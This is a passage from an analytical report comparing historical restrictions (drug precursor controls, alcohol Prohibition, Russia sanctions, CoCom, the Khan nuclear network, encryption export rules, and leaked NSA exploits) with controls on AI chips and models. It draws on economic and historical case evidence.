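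Other researchers look for causes among drug users. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal found that overdose deaths surged after each round of pandemic stimulus payments, and argue that the end of the payments helped bring deaths down. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they also suggest that the pandemic killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die later. Dasgupta notes that deaths fell earlier in some parts of the country, and that many users have cut back or no longer use drugs alone.

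Overdose deaths that did not involve fentanyl have stayed at roughly 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018, according to Midgette and Reuter. If fentanyl deaths had fallen only because users had less money, deaths from other drugs should have fallen too. Midgette and Reuter also find that access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and the ease of prescribing the treatment drug buprenorphine improved too little to explain a halving of fentanyl deaths. A shortage of fentanyl probably contributed, but its share of the decline is unknown.

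The shortage has also become uneven across regions. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026) uses urine tests from patients in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South. In the West they fell by 59 per cent until the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 per cent, to about 50 per cent above their starting level.

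A continuing shortage of Chinese chemicals cannot easily explain such a large rise in one region alone. The rise may be partly because western dealers switched from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Nationally, deaths were still falling, by 12 per cent in the year to March 2026, but they rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

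Substitutes are also appearing. The Cato Institute notes that toxicologists increasingly find nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids made from different precursors. In May 2026 the DEA warned that producers were combining fentanyl with other synthetic opioids and sedatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *DEA warns fentanyl in US has become 'more unpredictable and lethal'* (2026). A similar shift followed a heroin shortage in Australia in the early 2000s. The shortage reduced opioid overdose deaths by 60 per cent, and Reuter told Filter that the benefits were substantial even though methamphetamine use rose immediately afterwards.

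### Alcohol Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Nobody kept reliable records of illegal drinking, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from deaths, mental health records and crime. They estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to between 60 and 70 per cent. An estimate based only on the first year would have greatly overstated the ban's lasting effect, but even the later figures imply that people drank about a third less than before the ban.

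Alcohol consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in Prohibition's last years. This may mean that the ban hardly restrained drinking by then. But repeal came during the Depression, when many people had less money to spend on alcohol, and habits may have taken time to change. Consumption later returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

Jeffrey Miron's later work casts more doubt on the ban's effectiveness. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He considered three explanations: demand may be inelastic, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or black-market suppliers may have avoided enough regulation and tax to keep prices low. He found some support for the last. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that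 earlier state bans had a minimal effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause.

Cirrhosis deaths are an imperfect measure of drinking. They fall fairly soon when people drink less, because a damaged liver can recover, but a rise in drinking can take years or decades to raise them. Deaths could therefore have stayed low while drinking rose again. Researchers also disagree about how much of the decline before 1920 came from wartime and other federal policies, so estimates of Prohibition's effect depend heavily on the starting point.

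The Cato Institute reports that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it. If they drank only 60 to 70 per cent as much, the average price of alcohol must have risen by at least 43 to 67 per cent. That would fit the textbook prediction that banning a good with inelastic demand reduces purchases but increases spending, but not Miron's suggestion that prices hardly rose. Incomes changed a lot during the 1920s, so the spending figures alone can't show which is right.

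### The iron law of prohibition

The "iron law of prohibition" is the claim that harder enforcement leads sellers to offer more potent products. The price model implies this if the cost of hiding a drink depends on its volume, not its strength. If hiding a litre of any drink costs $4, that adds $80 to each litre of pure alcohol sold as beer with 5 per cent alcohol, but only $10 to each litre sold as whisky with 40 per cent. Whisky therefore becomes cheaper relative to beer, which gives even buyers who would have preferred beer a reason to switch.

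Several long-run changes fit the claim. Fentanyl, which is far more compact than heroin, displaced it in much of North America. Methamphetamine became purer after governments restricted its precursors, and nitazenes appeared after fentanyl became scarce. But critics say that the iron law lacks empirical support, and the precursor cases support this criticism because the immediate result in both was a weaker product. Methamphetamine purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent after the 1995 action, and fentanyl purity fell by more than half during the shortage that began in 2023.

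A difference in timescale could reconcile these observations. A sudden shortage encourages dealers to dilute what they have, while years of enforcement may encourage producers to develop something easier to hide. But if the law allows potency to rise or fall, it predicts little unless it specifies the timescale. The long-run examples also have other explanations. For instance, large-scale producers in Mexico could make purer methamphetamine than small US laboratories, regardless of policing.

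A better test of the iron law would compare illegal products with lawful ones. Computer chips become more powerful every few years even in a completely open market, so if smugglers carry the newest chips, their buyers may simply want what lawful customers want. A larger share of top-end chips in the illegal trade than in comparable lawful sales would be evidence for the iron law.

### Rerouted trade with Russia

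After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned exports of many dual-use goods to Russia, including microchips and machine parts. Customs services record lawful trade in such goods by product and destination, so economists can look for shipments that have changed route.

One way to estimate rerouting is to compare exports of restricted and unrestricted products to the same third country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of countries used to export $100 million of a restricted product to Russia each year and now exports $10 million. Its exports of that product to one of Russia's neighbours rise from $20 million to $50 million, while its exports of similar unrestricted products to that neighbour grow by 25 per cent. Without rerouting, the restricted exports to the neighbour should have grown to only $25 million. If the extra $25 million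 all went on to Russia, it would replace about 28 per cent of the $90 million in lost direct trade.

Economists can also compare an exporter's records with those of the supposed importer. Goods that left Germany for Kyrgyzstan but never appear in Kyrgyz statistics may have ended up somewhere else. Neither method proves that a particular shipment reached Russia, and the neighbour may have had its own reasons to buy more, such as companies moving there from Russia.

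In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov studied trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They found that exports to these countries rose, particularly for sanctioned products, but by much less than direct trade with Russia fell. They cautioned that even a small flow could matter if it supplied goods Russia could not easily get elsewhere.

Looking only at Russia's neighbours misses much larger routes through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Kyiv School of Economics, 2024) uses Russian import records to cover all suppliers. Russian imports of the goods that Ukraine's allies considered most important on the battlefield were worth only 10 per cent less in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Imports of a wider group of critical components fell by about 29 per cent.

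Those figures are values, however, and Russian buyers were paying higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland estimated in 2025 that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for the same goods sold to other countries. If prices rise by 50 per cent and total spending falls by 10 per cent, the buyer gets 40 per cent fewer goods. The value figures may therefore considerably understate the effect of the controls.

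Prices calculated from customs records are usually a shipment's value divided by its weight or number of items, so a switch to better models looks like a price rise. Traders may also misreport what they ship. The military effect of a shortage depends on which buyers go without, since Russia could give weapons factories priority for scarce parts and leave civilian firms short.

### How the cases compare with AI

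| Restriction | Early effect | Later course | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Hospital admissions fell by 50% | Price recovered within 4 months, other measures mostly within 18 | Other precursors and distributors |
| Possible fentanyl precursor controls, 2023 | Powder purity fell by about 56% by the end of 2024 | Urine concentrations stayed lower in three US regions but rebounded in the West | Other synthetic opioids and sedatives |
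| Alcohol Prohibition, 1920 | Consumption fell by about 70% on one estimate | Recovered to 60–70% of its earlier level within several years | Illegally made or imported alcohol |
| Dual-use exports to Russia, 2022 | Direct trade with sanctioning countries fell sharply | Imports of battlefield goods were worth 10% less than before by 2023 | Chinese goods and third-country routes |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the restrictions. In each case, the early effect was larger than the lasting one because suppliers needed time to adapt. Controls on AI chips should follow the same pattern to some extent, since smugglers also need time to set up companies and find routes. An estimate made soon after a new chip control is introduced is therefore likely to overstate its long-term effect.

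The recovery could still be much slower for chips than for precursors. Many chemical companies can make a precursor or a substitute for it, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and building a rival industry takes years. Smugglers, however, don't need a new manufacturer if a buyer abroad is willing to pass on chips bought lawfully. In this respect, the Russian case is a closer guide than the drug trade.

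Russia could buy many of the goods it lost to sanctions from China, a much larger manufacturing economy that had not joined them. China has no comparable outside supplier of the most advanced AI chips, so its buyers must rely more on smuggling, remote access or domestic production. Its lost chip imports should therefore be harder to replace than the goods Russia lost, although China's own industry is far larger than Russia's.

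Chips also last for years, while drug users must buy again after each use. Suppose a company owns 100 chips and normally adds 50 a year. If a control halves its purchases, it will have 125 chips at the end of the year instead of 150, only 17 per cent fewer. A restriction that sharply cuts new supply can therefore take a long time to reduce the total computing power available. Its effect may also grow each year, as the old chips become less competitive with the newer ones that rivals add.

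Trade data would miss part of the market for AI computing power. Customs categories are often too broad to separate an advanced AI chip from an ordinary processor, and a company that rents computing power abroad imports nothing. The most direct measure would be how much computing power the restricted group uses, but outsiders rarely have that information.

Access to a hosted AI model is more like a drug supply in one way, because customers need it again for each use. Cutting it off takes effect immediately, but if resellers replace closed accounts within hours, supply also recovers much faster than it did for methamphetamine. Leaked model weights fit none of these cases, because people who have them do not need another delivery. Later controls can only make it harder to get the computing power to run them.

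## Case histories of physical technology: Cold War machine tools and nuclear equipment

Sanctions on Russia leaked partly because China and other large suppliers had not joined them. During the Cold War, the main Western suppliers tried to act together by coordinating their technology embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and was the forerunner of the Wassenaar Arrangement. By 1988, its 16 members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

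### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom's members agreed on separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list covered dual-use technology such as computers and jet engines. Members banned sales of the most sensitive goods unless they all approved an exception. They capped sales of some other goods and only monitored how buyers used the least sensitive ones. By one estimate, the number of banned items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and was 149 in 1976.

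A company that wanted an exception to the embargo applied through its government, and representatives of CoCom's members met weekly to decide. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although its own exporters had made 419 of the requests. Companies had little reason to apply for sales they expected CoCom to reject, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the embargo had little effect.

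Members had different amounts to lose from restricting trade with the East. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade with the East, which gave Washington strong leverage over its allies. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that East-West trade later made up only 1.7 per cent of US exports, but 2 to 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger European countries. French officials also suspected other members of blocking a sale until their own companies could offer the same product.

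Each government decided which sales to submit to CoCom, so a member could avoid a refusal by not asking. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because France already supplied similar machines. But France had never sought CoCom's approval and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom rejected the American company's application. The embargo had shifted the business to France without keeping presses from the Soviet Union.

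Enforcement was just as uneven. Wrubel reports that Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Department of Commerce had 488. In Japan, the ministry that licensed exports also promoted them.

German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that commercial rivalry helped fill these gaps because companies watched their competitors for illegal sales. Rivalry had the opposite effect on Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba.

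### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine refused a request from Soviet buyers for advanced milling machines, and a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled the order, according to an investigation by Toshiba's lawyers summarised in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. When Soviet officials returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to do whatever it took to win the business.

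The machines were for shaping ships' propellers. A smoother propeller makes less noise, which helps a submarine avoid detection. Cutting one requires a machine that can move along several axes at once, and CoCom banned sales of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc.

In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computers that controlled them and software for designing propellers. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million.

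Both companies obtained export licences by lying. Toshiba Machine renamed its MBP-110 model the TDP 70/110, declared that it had only two axes, and said it would go to a civilian site in Leningrad to improve the electricity supply. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers would control simpler machines. After the first four machines reached Leningrad, Kongsberg's employees restored their full capability, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. Wrubel writes that no Japanese official noticed that the machine shipped was not the one on the licence.

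Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. A former employee of Wako Koeki, a small trading company that had brought the parties together, reported it in a letter. Japanese officials said he had first asked for money to stay silent. Pentagon officials, however, said they had worked out the sale from a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, records that the United States confronted Japan twice in 1986 and that Japan denied the allegations both times. Meanwhile, Toshiba Machine's staff were burning records in the factory's furnaces. Japan admitted the violation only in mid-1987, after reports in the US press.

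The criminal penalties were light. Japan's three-year time limit for prosecution had expired for the machine sales, so prosecutors could charge only later sales of parts and software. In March 1988 a court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of the value of the contracts.

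A one-year ban on exports to communist countries hurt far more, costing Toshiba Machine an estimated $100 million or more in sales. Assuming the lost sales would have been as profitable as the illegal ones, the illegal deals were worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below about 28 per cent. The parent company's two top executives also resigned, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, and the US Congress passed sanctions against both firms.

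### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London.

Toshiba's employees said they had seen French milling machines already at work when they installed their own in 1983. A US government source replied that Soviet submarines became quiet only after Toshiba's machines arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. But by the time of the verdict six months later, US officials had given conflicting accounts of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. Soviet engineers also knew what to fix, because the spy John Walker had warned the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking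 its submarines by their propeller noise.

The Pentagon had a reason to make the damage sound large. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many Defense Department officials used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines. Toshiba had an equally strong reason to blame the French. The machines probably helped the Soviets, but the public evidence doesn't support any of the precise figures.

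Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with Kongsberg's controls, 140 of them over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many of the machines went to military plants. If Toshiba Machine had refused again in 1981, the buyers could have tried other companies.

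Without CoCom's rules, the Soviet Union could have bought the machines legally and sooner. The first nine-axis machines took about 32 months from contract to installation, so similar machines ordered in 1975 would have been running by about 1978, five or six years before the illegal ones were. Five or six years is a rough upper estimate of the delay, because it assumes that Toshiba could have supplied equally good machines in 1975 and that the French machines were much worse. If the French machines were good enough, the embargo caused almost no delay.

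The *Los Angeles Times* article *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reports that CoCom's members agreed in January 1988 to enforce their controls more strictly and shorten the list of controlled goods.

### The Soviet shopping list

The propeller machines were a small part of the Soviet effort to acquire foreign technology. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over some 4,000 documents about this effort. They identified more than 200 officers who collected technology abroad, and listed what the Soviet Union had obtained and what it still wanted. Weiss, who worked on the staff of the US National Security Council, had suspected such a programme for years but could not prove it. He recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that the documents confirmed his worst fears.

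*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, published by the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1985, described how Soviet defence ministries sent requests to a central commission, which assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, trade officials and others. Each year these collectors obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents, and more than 5,000 military research projects benefited. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the US F-18 fighter alone had saved about five years of work on a new radar.

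Much of this was not illicit diffusion, since about 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified and most of those were under no other restriction. But about three quarters of the documents and equipment that Soviet officials considered most significant were probably secret, embargoed or otherwise controlled.

Weiss writes that the KGB's technology collectors met two thirds to three quarters of their requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts the figure for the whole programme at about one third a year. Both could be right if unmet requests stayed on the list, because collectors who met a third of the outstanding requests each year would have met about 70 per cent of the original list after three years. The Office took the unmet two thirds as a strong sign that Western security and export controls had some effect, but the Soviet ministries may have asked for more than anyone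 could deliver.

The estimates of value are even weaker. Soviet ministries reported saving at least 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. The Office acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, though it thought these figures were conservative. Over the same five years, the commission had about 2.5 billion roubles to spend on purchases. If it spent most of that, the programme may have cost more than it saved. However, the reported savings cover only some acquisitions, and a military might pay extra to get a better weapon sooner.

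The Soviet officials who supplied the figures wanted to show success, and the Pentagon, which published them, wanted tighter export controls, so both had reason to prefer large numbers. The documents are good evidence of the programme's existence and of what it sought, but poor evidence of how much it strengthened the Soviet military.

These cases also show how a restriction can push a buyer into illegal channels. A Soviet state committee first tried to obtain technology openly and turned to the intelligence services when that failed, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). Yet greater openness gave Soviet spies new opportunities. When the United States expanded scientific exchanges in the 1970s, about a third of one 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. At Boeing,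 a visitor put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

Computers are the best evidence that the embargo held in some areas. In 1974 the United States allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers to communist countries but continued to ban the largest. Soviet engineers copied IBM mainframes and an Intel microprocessor, but Weiss cites a former adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev who put the Soviet Union about 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics. The country never built a supercomputer of its own. The embargo was only one cause of the lag. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also blamed excessive secrecy and poor incentives in Soviet industry. Soviet engineers also couldn't copy a chip until someone else had made it, and the Office expected copying to take longer as chips became more complex.

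Vetrov's documents also allowed the United States to tamper with the supply. Weiss proposed feeding the Soviet collectors products that would appear genuine but fail later. By his account, the CIA got faulty chips into military equipment and defective turbines onto a gas pipeline. He expected the scheme to work even if the KGB discovered it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had stolen. In the economic model's terms, the fakes raised the cost of evasion without any seizures. Weiss says the operation was a great success, but he is not a neutral judge because he proposed it.

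### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, first got hold of nuclear secrets through an ordinary job. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Khan copied the designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers, and returned to Pakistan in December 1975.

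India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their rules. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in 1976, and in 1978 France backed out of a contract to build a plutonium separation plant there.

The export rules covered complete plants and specialised nuclear equipment much better than industrial parts. Khan's buyers therefore ordered the parts separately, often from Urenco's own suppliers. They bought valves and gas-handling equipment in Switzerland, more than 6,000 hardened steel tubes in the Netherlands, and inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, in Britain. Many of the sellers needed no licence. When Britain added the inverters to its export controls in 1978, Pakistani agents began buying components for them through small firms in Canada, where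 police seized a shipment in 1980.

By the mid-1980s Pakistan could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Khan had ordered more parts than Pakistan needed, and his laboratory was replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with a better model, the P-2. In 1987 his associates met Iranian officials in Dubai and sold them designs and sample parts. An offer to Iraq in 1990 did not lead to a sale, but two more customers followed.

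| Customer | Main dealings | What it received | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 and the mid-1990s | P-1 and P-2 drawings, and parts for about 500 P-1 centrifuges | First enriched uranium in a linked set of centrifuges in 2006 |
| North Korea | 1990s to about 2000 | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf | Showed visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 |
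| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete P-1 centrifuges, parts for 200 more, and drawings of a nuclear weapon | Gave up the programme in 2003 without a working plant |

Libya also ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, far more than Khan could supply from surplus stock. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and Khan's main deputy, arranged for factories in several countries to make the parts. Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia machined aluminium components and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. A South African workshop built the pipework, Turkish firms supplied electrical equipment, and Swiss and German engineers provided expertise. Many of the goods passed through Dubai, where traders could re-export them with few checks and false papers hid the final customer.

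American and British intelligence had sources inside the network by then, including Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked at the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 the German owner of the ship BBC China diverted it to an Italian port at their request, and officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed one container, which arrived in Tripoli in March 2004. Libya had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months, and in December 2003 it announced it would abandon its nuclear weapons programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan said he had acted without the government's approval, but he later withdrew the confession. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

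### Whether denial created Khan's network

Pakistan's leaders had decided to seek a bomb by 1972, and Khan had already taken the centrifuge designs when Canada and France withdrew. Denial therefore created neither the demand nor the original leak, which came from a lawful contractor with weak security, but it did shape how Pakistan bought the equipment. Because Pakistan could not order a whole plant, its agents spent years finding companies that would make individual parts and learning to hide the final customer. Some of the European businessmen who sold to Pakistan in the 1970s were still involved when the network supplied Libya. This is the best evidence in these cases that restricting one buyer can create a black market that later serves others.

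The network also depended on Khan's freedom to sell as an official, and Pakistan's government failed to stop him. Western policy was also inconsistent. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan an important ally.

Unrestricted supply would almost certainly have spread the technology faster. India's nuclear test showed that even equipment sold for peaceful use could contribute to a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members supply under inspection, which might have removed some honest buyers from the black market. But Iran and Libya were already members when they bought from Khan.

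The length of the delay depended heavily on the buyer. Pakistan had Khan, his trained staff and a list of suppliers, and it needed about a decade after he returned to produce enough material for a bomb. Iran needed 19 years from its first purchase to enrich uranium in a linked set of centrifuges, though it suspended work for part of that time. Libya reportedly spent up to $100 million over six years and never had a working plant. Export controls explain only some of this. Centrifuges spin very fast and fail if the parts are slightly wrong, so a buyer without skilled engineers can have the drawings and most of the parts and still be unable to enrich uranium.

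Investigators removed Libya's centrifuges, but the network's designs were harder to recover. Swiss investigators found nuclear weapon designs on the Tinner family's computers, and nobody knows how many other copies exist.

### Cases that nobody hears about

Three insiders, a trading company's former employee, a KGB colonel and a Swiss engineer, played a large part in exposing the three operations. Customs inspections of cargo alone did not uncover any of them. Operations whose members stay loyal may never appear in a case history, and those that do appear may be unusually large, careless or quarrelsome. The record of exposed operations is also incomplete, because officials at Norway's trade ministry destroyed important documents on the machine tool sales and Switzerland destroyed much of its evidence from the Tinner investigation.

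Successful denial leaves even less evidence. A company that turns down a suspicious order has no reason to publicise it, and CoCom's count of refusals doesn't show whether the buyer found the goods elsewhere. Outsiders know that Toshiba Machine obeyed the rules in the mid-1970s only because the company later broke them and its parent hired lawyers to find out why.

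## Case histories of copyable technology: encryption and hacking tools

Libya had drawings and parts for centrifuges and still could not enrich uranium, whereas anyone who obtains a working program can run it without the skill needed to write it. The United States nevertheless controlled exports of strong encryption for decades, and intelligence agencies and their suppliers still try to keep their hacking tools secret.

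### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, and US export law classed it as a munition. In 1976 two researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that let people communicate securely even if they had never met. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces the debate over the public's right to use encryption to this discovery.

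The US government first tried to control cryptographic research and failed. It then used export rules to influence what companies sold, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). Each export of a munition needed a licence naming the final customer. Approval took weeks or months, and companies that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer was.

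In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster export approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and a personal computer of the time could crack one in about a month. The government's standard for unclassified data used 56-bit keys, which are about 65,000 times harder to crack. Many companies exported weakened versions of their products to meet the limit. In January 1997 a graduate student in California broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers.

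In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than US export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but the government dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation.

Diffie and Landau suggest that the decision is explained by a book in which MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program. The typeface was easy for computers to scan, and the government never challenged the implied claim that the First Amendment protected the book like any other. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild a newer version of PGP, so nobody had to export a file. The State Department had already drawn this odd distinction between printed and electronic code in 1994,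 when it let the engineer Philip Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court ruled that source code is protected speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the export rules were unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein never got a final ruling on whether it could restrict the publication of code.

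By then the controls were weakening. The Clinton administration took most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. It offered to let companies export stronger products if they kept copies of the keys, but dropped that condition under pressure from industry and campaigners. New rules in January 2000 removed nearly all limits on retail products. The EU abolished controls on trade among its members the same year, and the United States then relaxed its rules for exports to them, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019).

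### Did the encryption controls fail?

Kehl and colleagues argue that there was little evidence the controls were achieving their goals. Foreign-made encryption was readily available by the mid-1990s, and experts projected that US companies would lose billions of dollars. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* attributes the controls' failure to the ease of copying code.

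Diffie and Landau also criticised the controls, but thought them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, even inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a stronger version at home was expensive and showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Adding security to a finished product was also difficult, so the export limit affected the design of products sold to Americans too.

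Both accounts can be right because they concern different groups of users. From 1991, a determined criminal or dissident could use PGP, so the controls did little to keep strong encryption from such people. The controls mattered much more for most people, who used whatever came with their software. The NSA could still benefit from the controls even if some of its targets used PGP. Its equipment had only a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording, and an encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt.

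The length of the delay is uncertain. Export limits could have delayed strong encryption in mass-market products for most of the 1990s, but Diffie and Landau also blame technical difficulty and weak demand. In a 1999 experiment, only a third of participants correctly signed and encrypted an email with PGP within 90 minutes. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls ended, fewer than half of the pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted. Companies would probably have adopted strong encryption slowly even without export limits.

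The weakened versions also outlasted the policy, leaving lawful users at risk long after the rules had stopped hindering foreign ones. In March and May 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who could intercept a connection force it to use export-grade encryption. Both worked because much software still supported the weak ciphers for compatibility. The Logjam researchers estimated that they could compromise connections to 7 per cent of the most popular encrypted websites. There is no good estimate of how often anyone used either flaw to do harm.

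### The Shadow Brokers leak

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to get into a device. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no patch, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it. An intelligence agency has reason to keep such a tool secret, because otherwise a rival could use it or the maker could fix the flaw.

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some of the NSA's hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The auction raised almost nothing. Bidders could not inspect the tools first, and a winner could not stop the group from reselling or publishing them. On 14 April 2017 the group released a larger collection for free. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

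Attackers used tools from that release within a month. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, began on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Common estimates of the worldwide damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion. The British government put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million. NotPetya followed on 27 June, and the two governments blamed it on the Russian military. The White House estimated its damage at more than $10 billion, while an early estimate by the risk-modelling firm Cyence was $850 million, so these totals are imprecise. They also overstate the effect of the leak, since NotPetya had other ways to spread and the attackers might have found other tools.

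Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Many computers still lacked the patch when WannaCry struck 59 days after its release and when NotPetya struck 105 days after it. A patch reduces the value of a leaked exploit only as people install it. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before warning Microsoft. An earlier warning would have deprived the agency of a valuable tool but given users years to protect themselves, which is one argument for disclosure deadlines.

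Some of the tools had probably spread before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers' first post. Symantec suggested that the group might have captured the tools when the NSA used them in an attack. Using a hacking tool can expose it to the target, so an agency can lose control of it even if no one steals or leaks it.

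### The Trenchant case

Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the United States and close allies. Peter Williams, who had worked for Australian intelligence, became its general manager in October 2024. By then he had spent more than two years selling the company's tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government.

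Williams stole at least eight components, according to court documents summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He stole them between April 2022 and August 2025. His contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received $1.3 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

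Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports from court records that Williams agreed to sell the first exploit for about $240,000 and signed a $2 million contract for another in December 2023. The $2 million price matched a reward that Operation Zero had advertised publicly. The broker typically paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked and the rest only if it kept working. In one case, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. These terms suggest that a copy of an exploit can lose much of its value without someone to maintain it.

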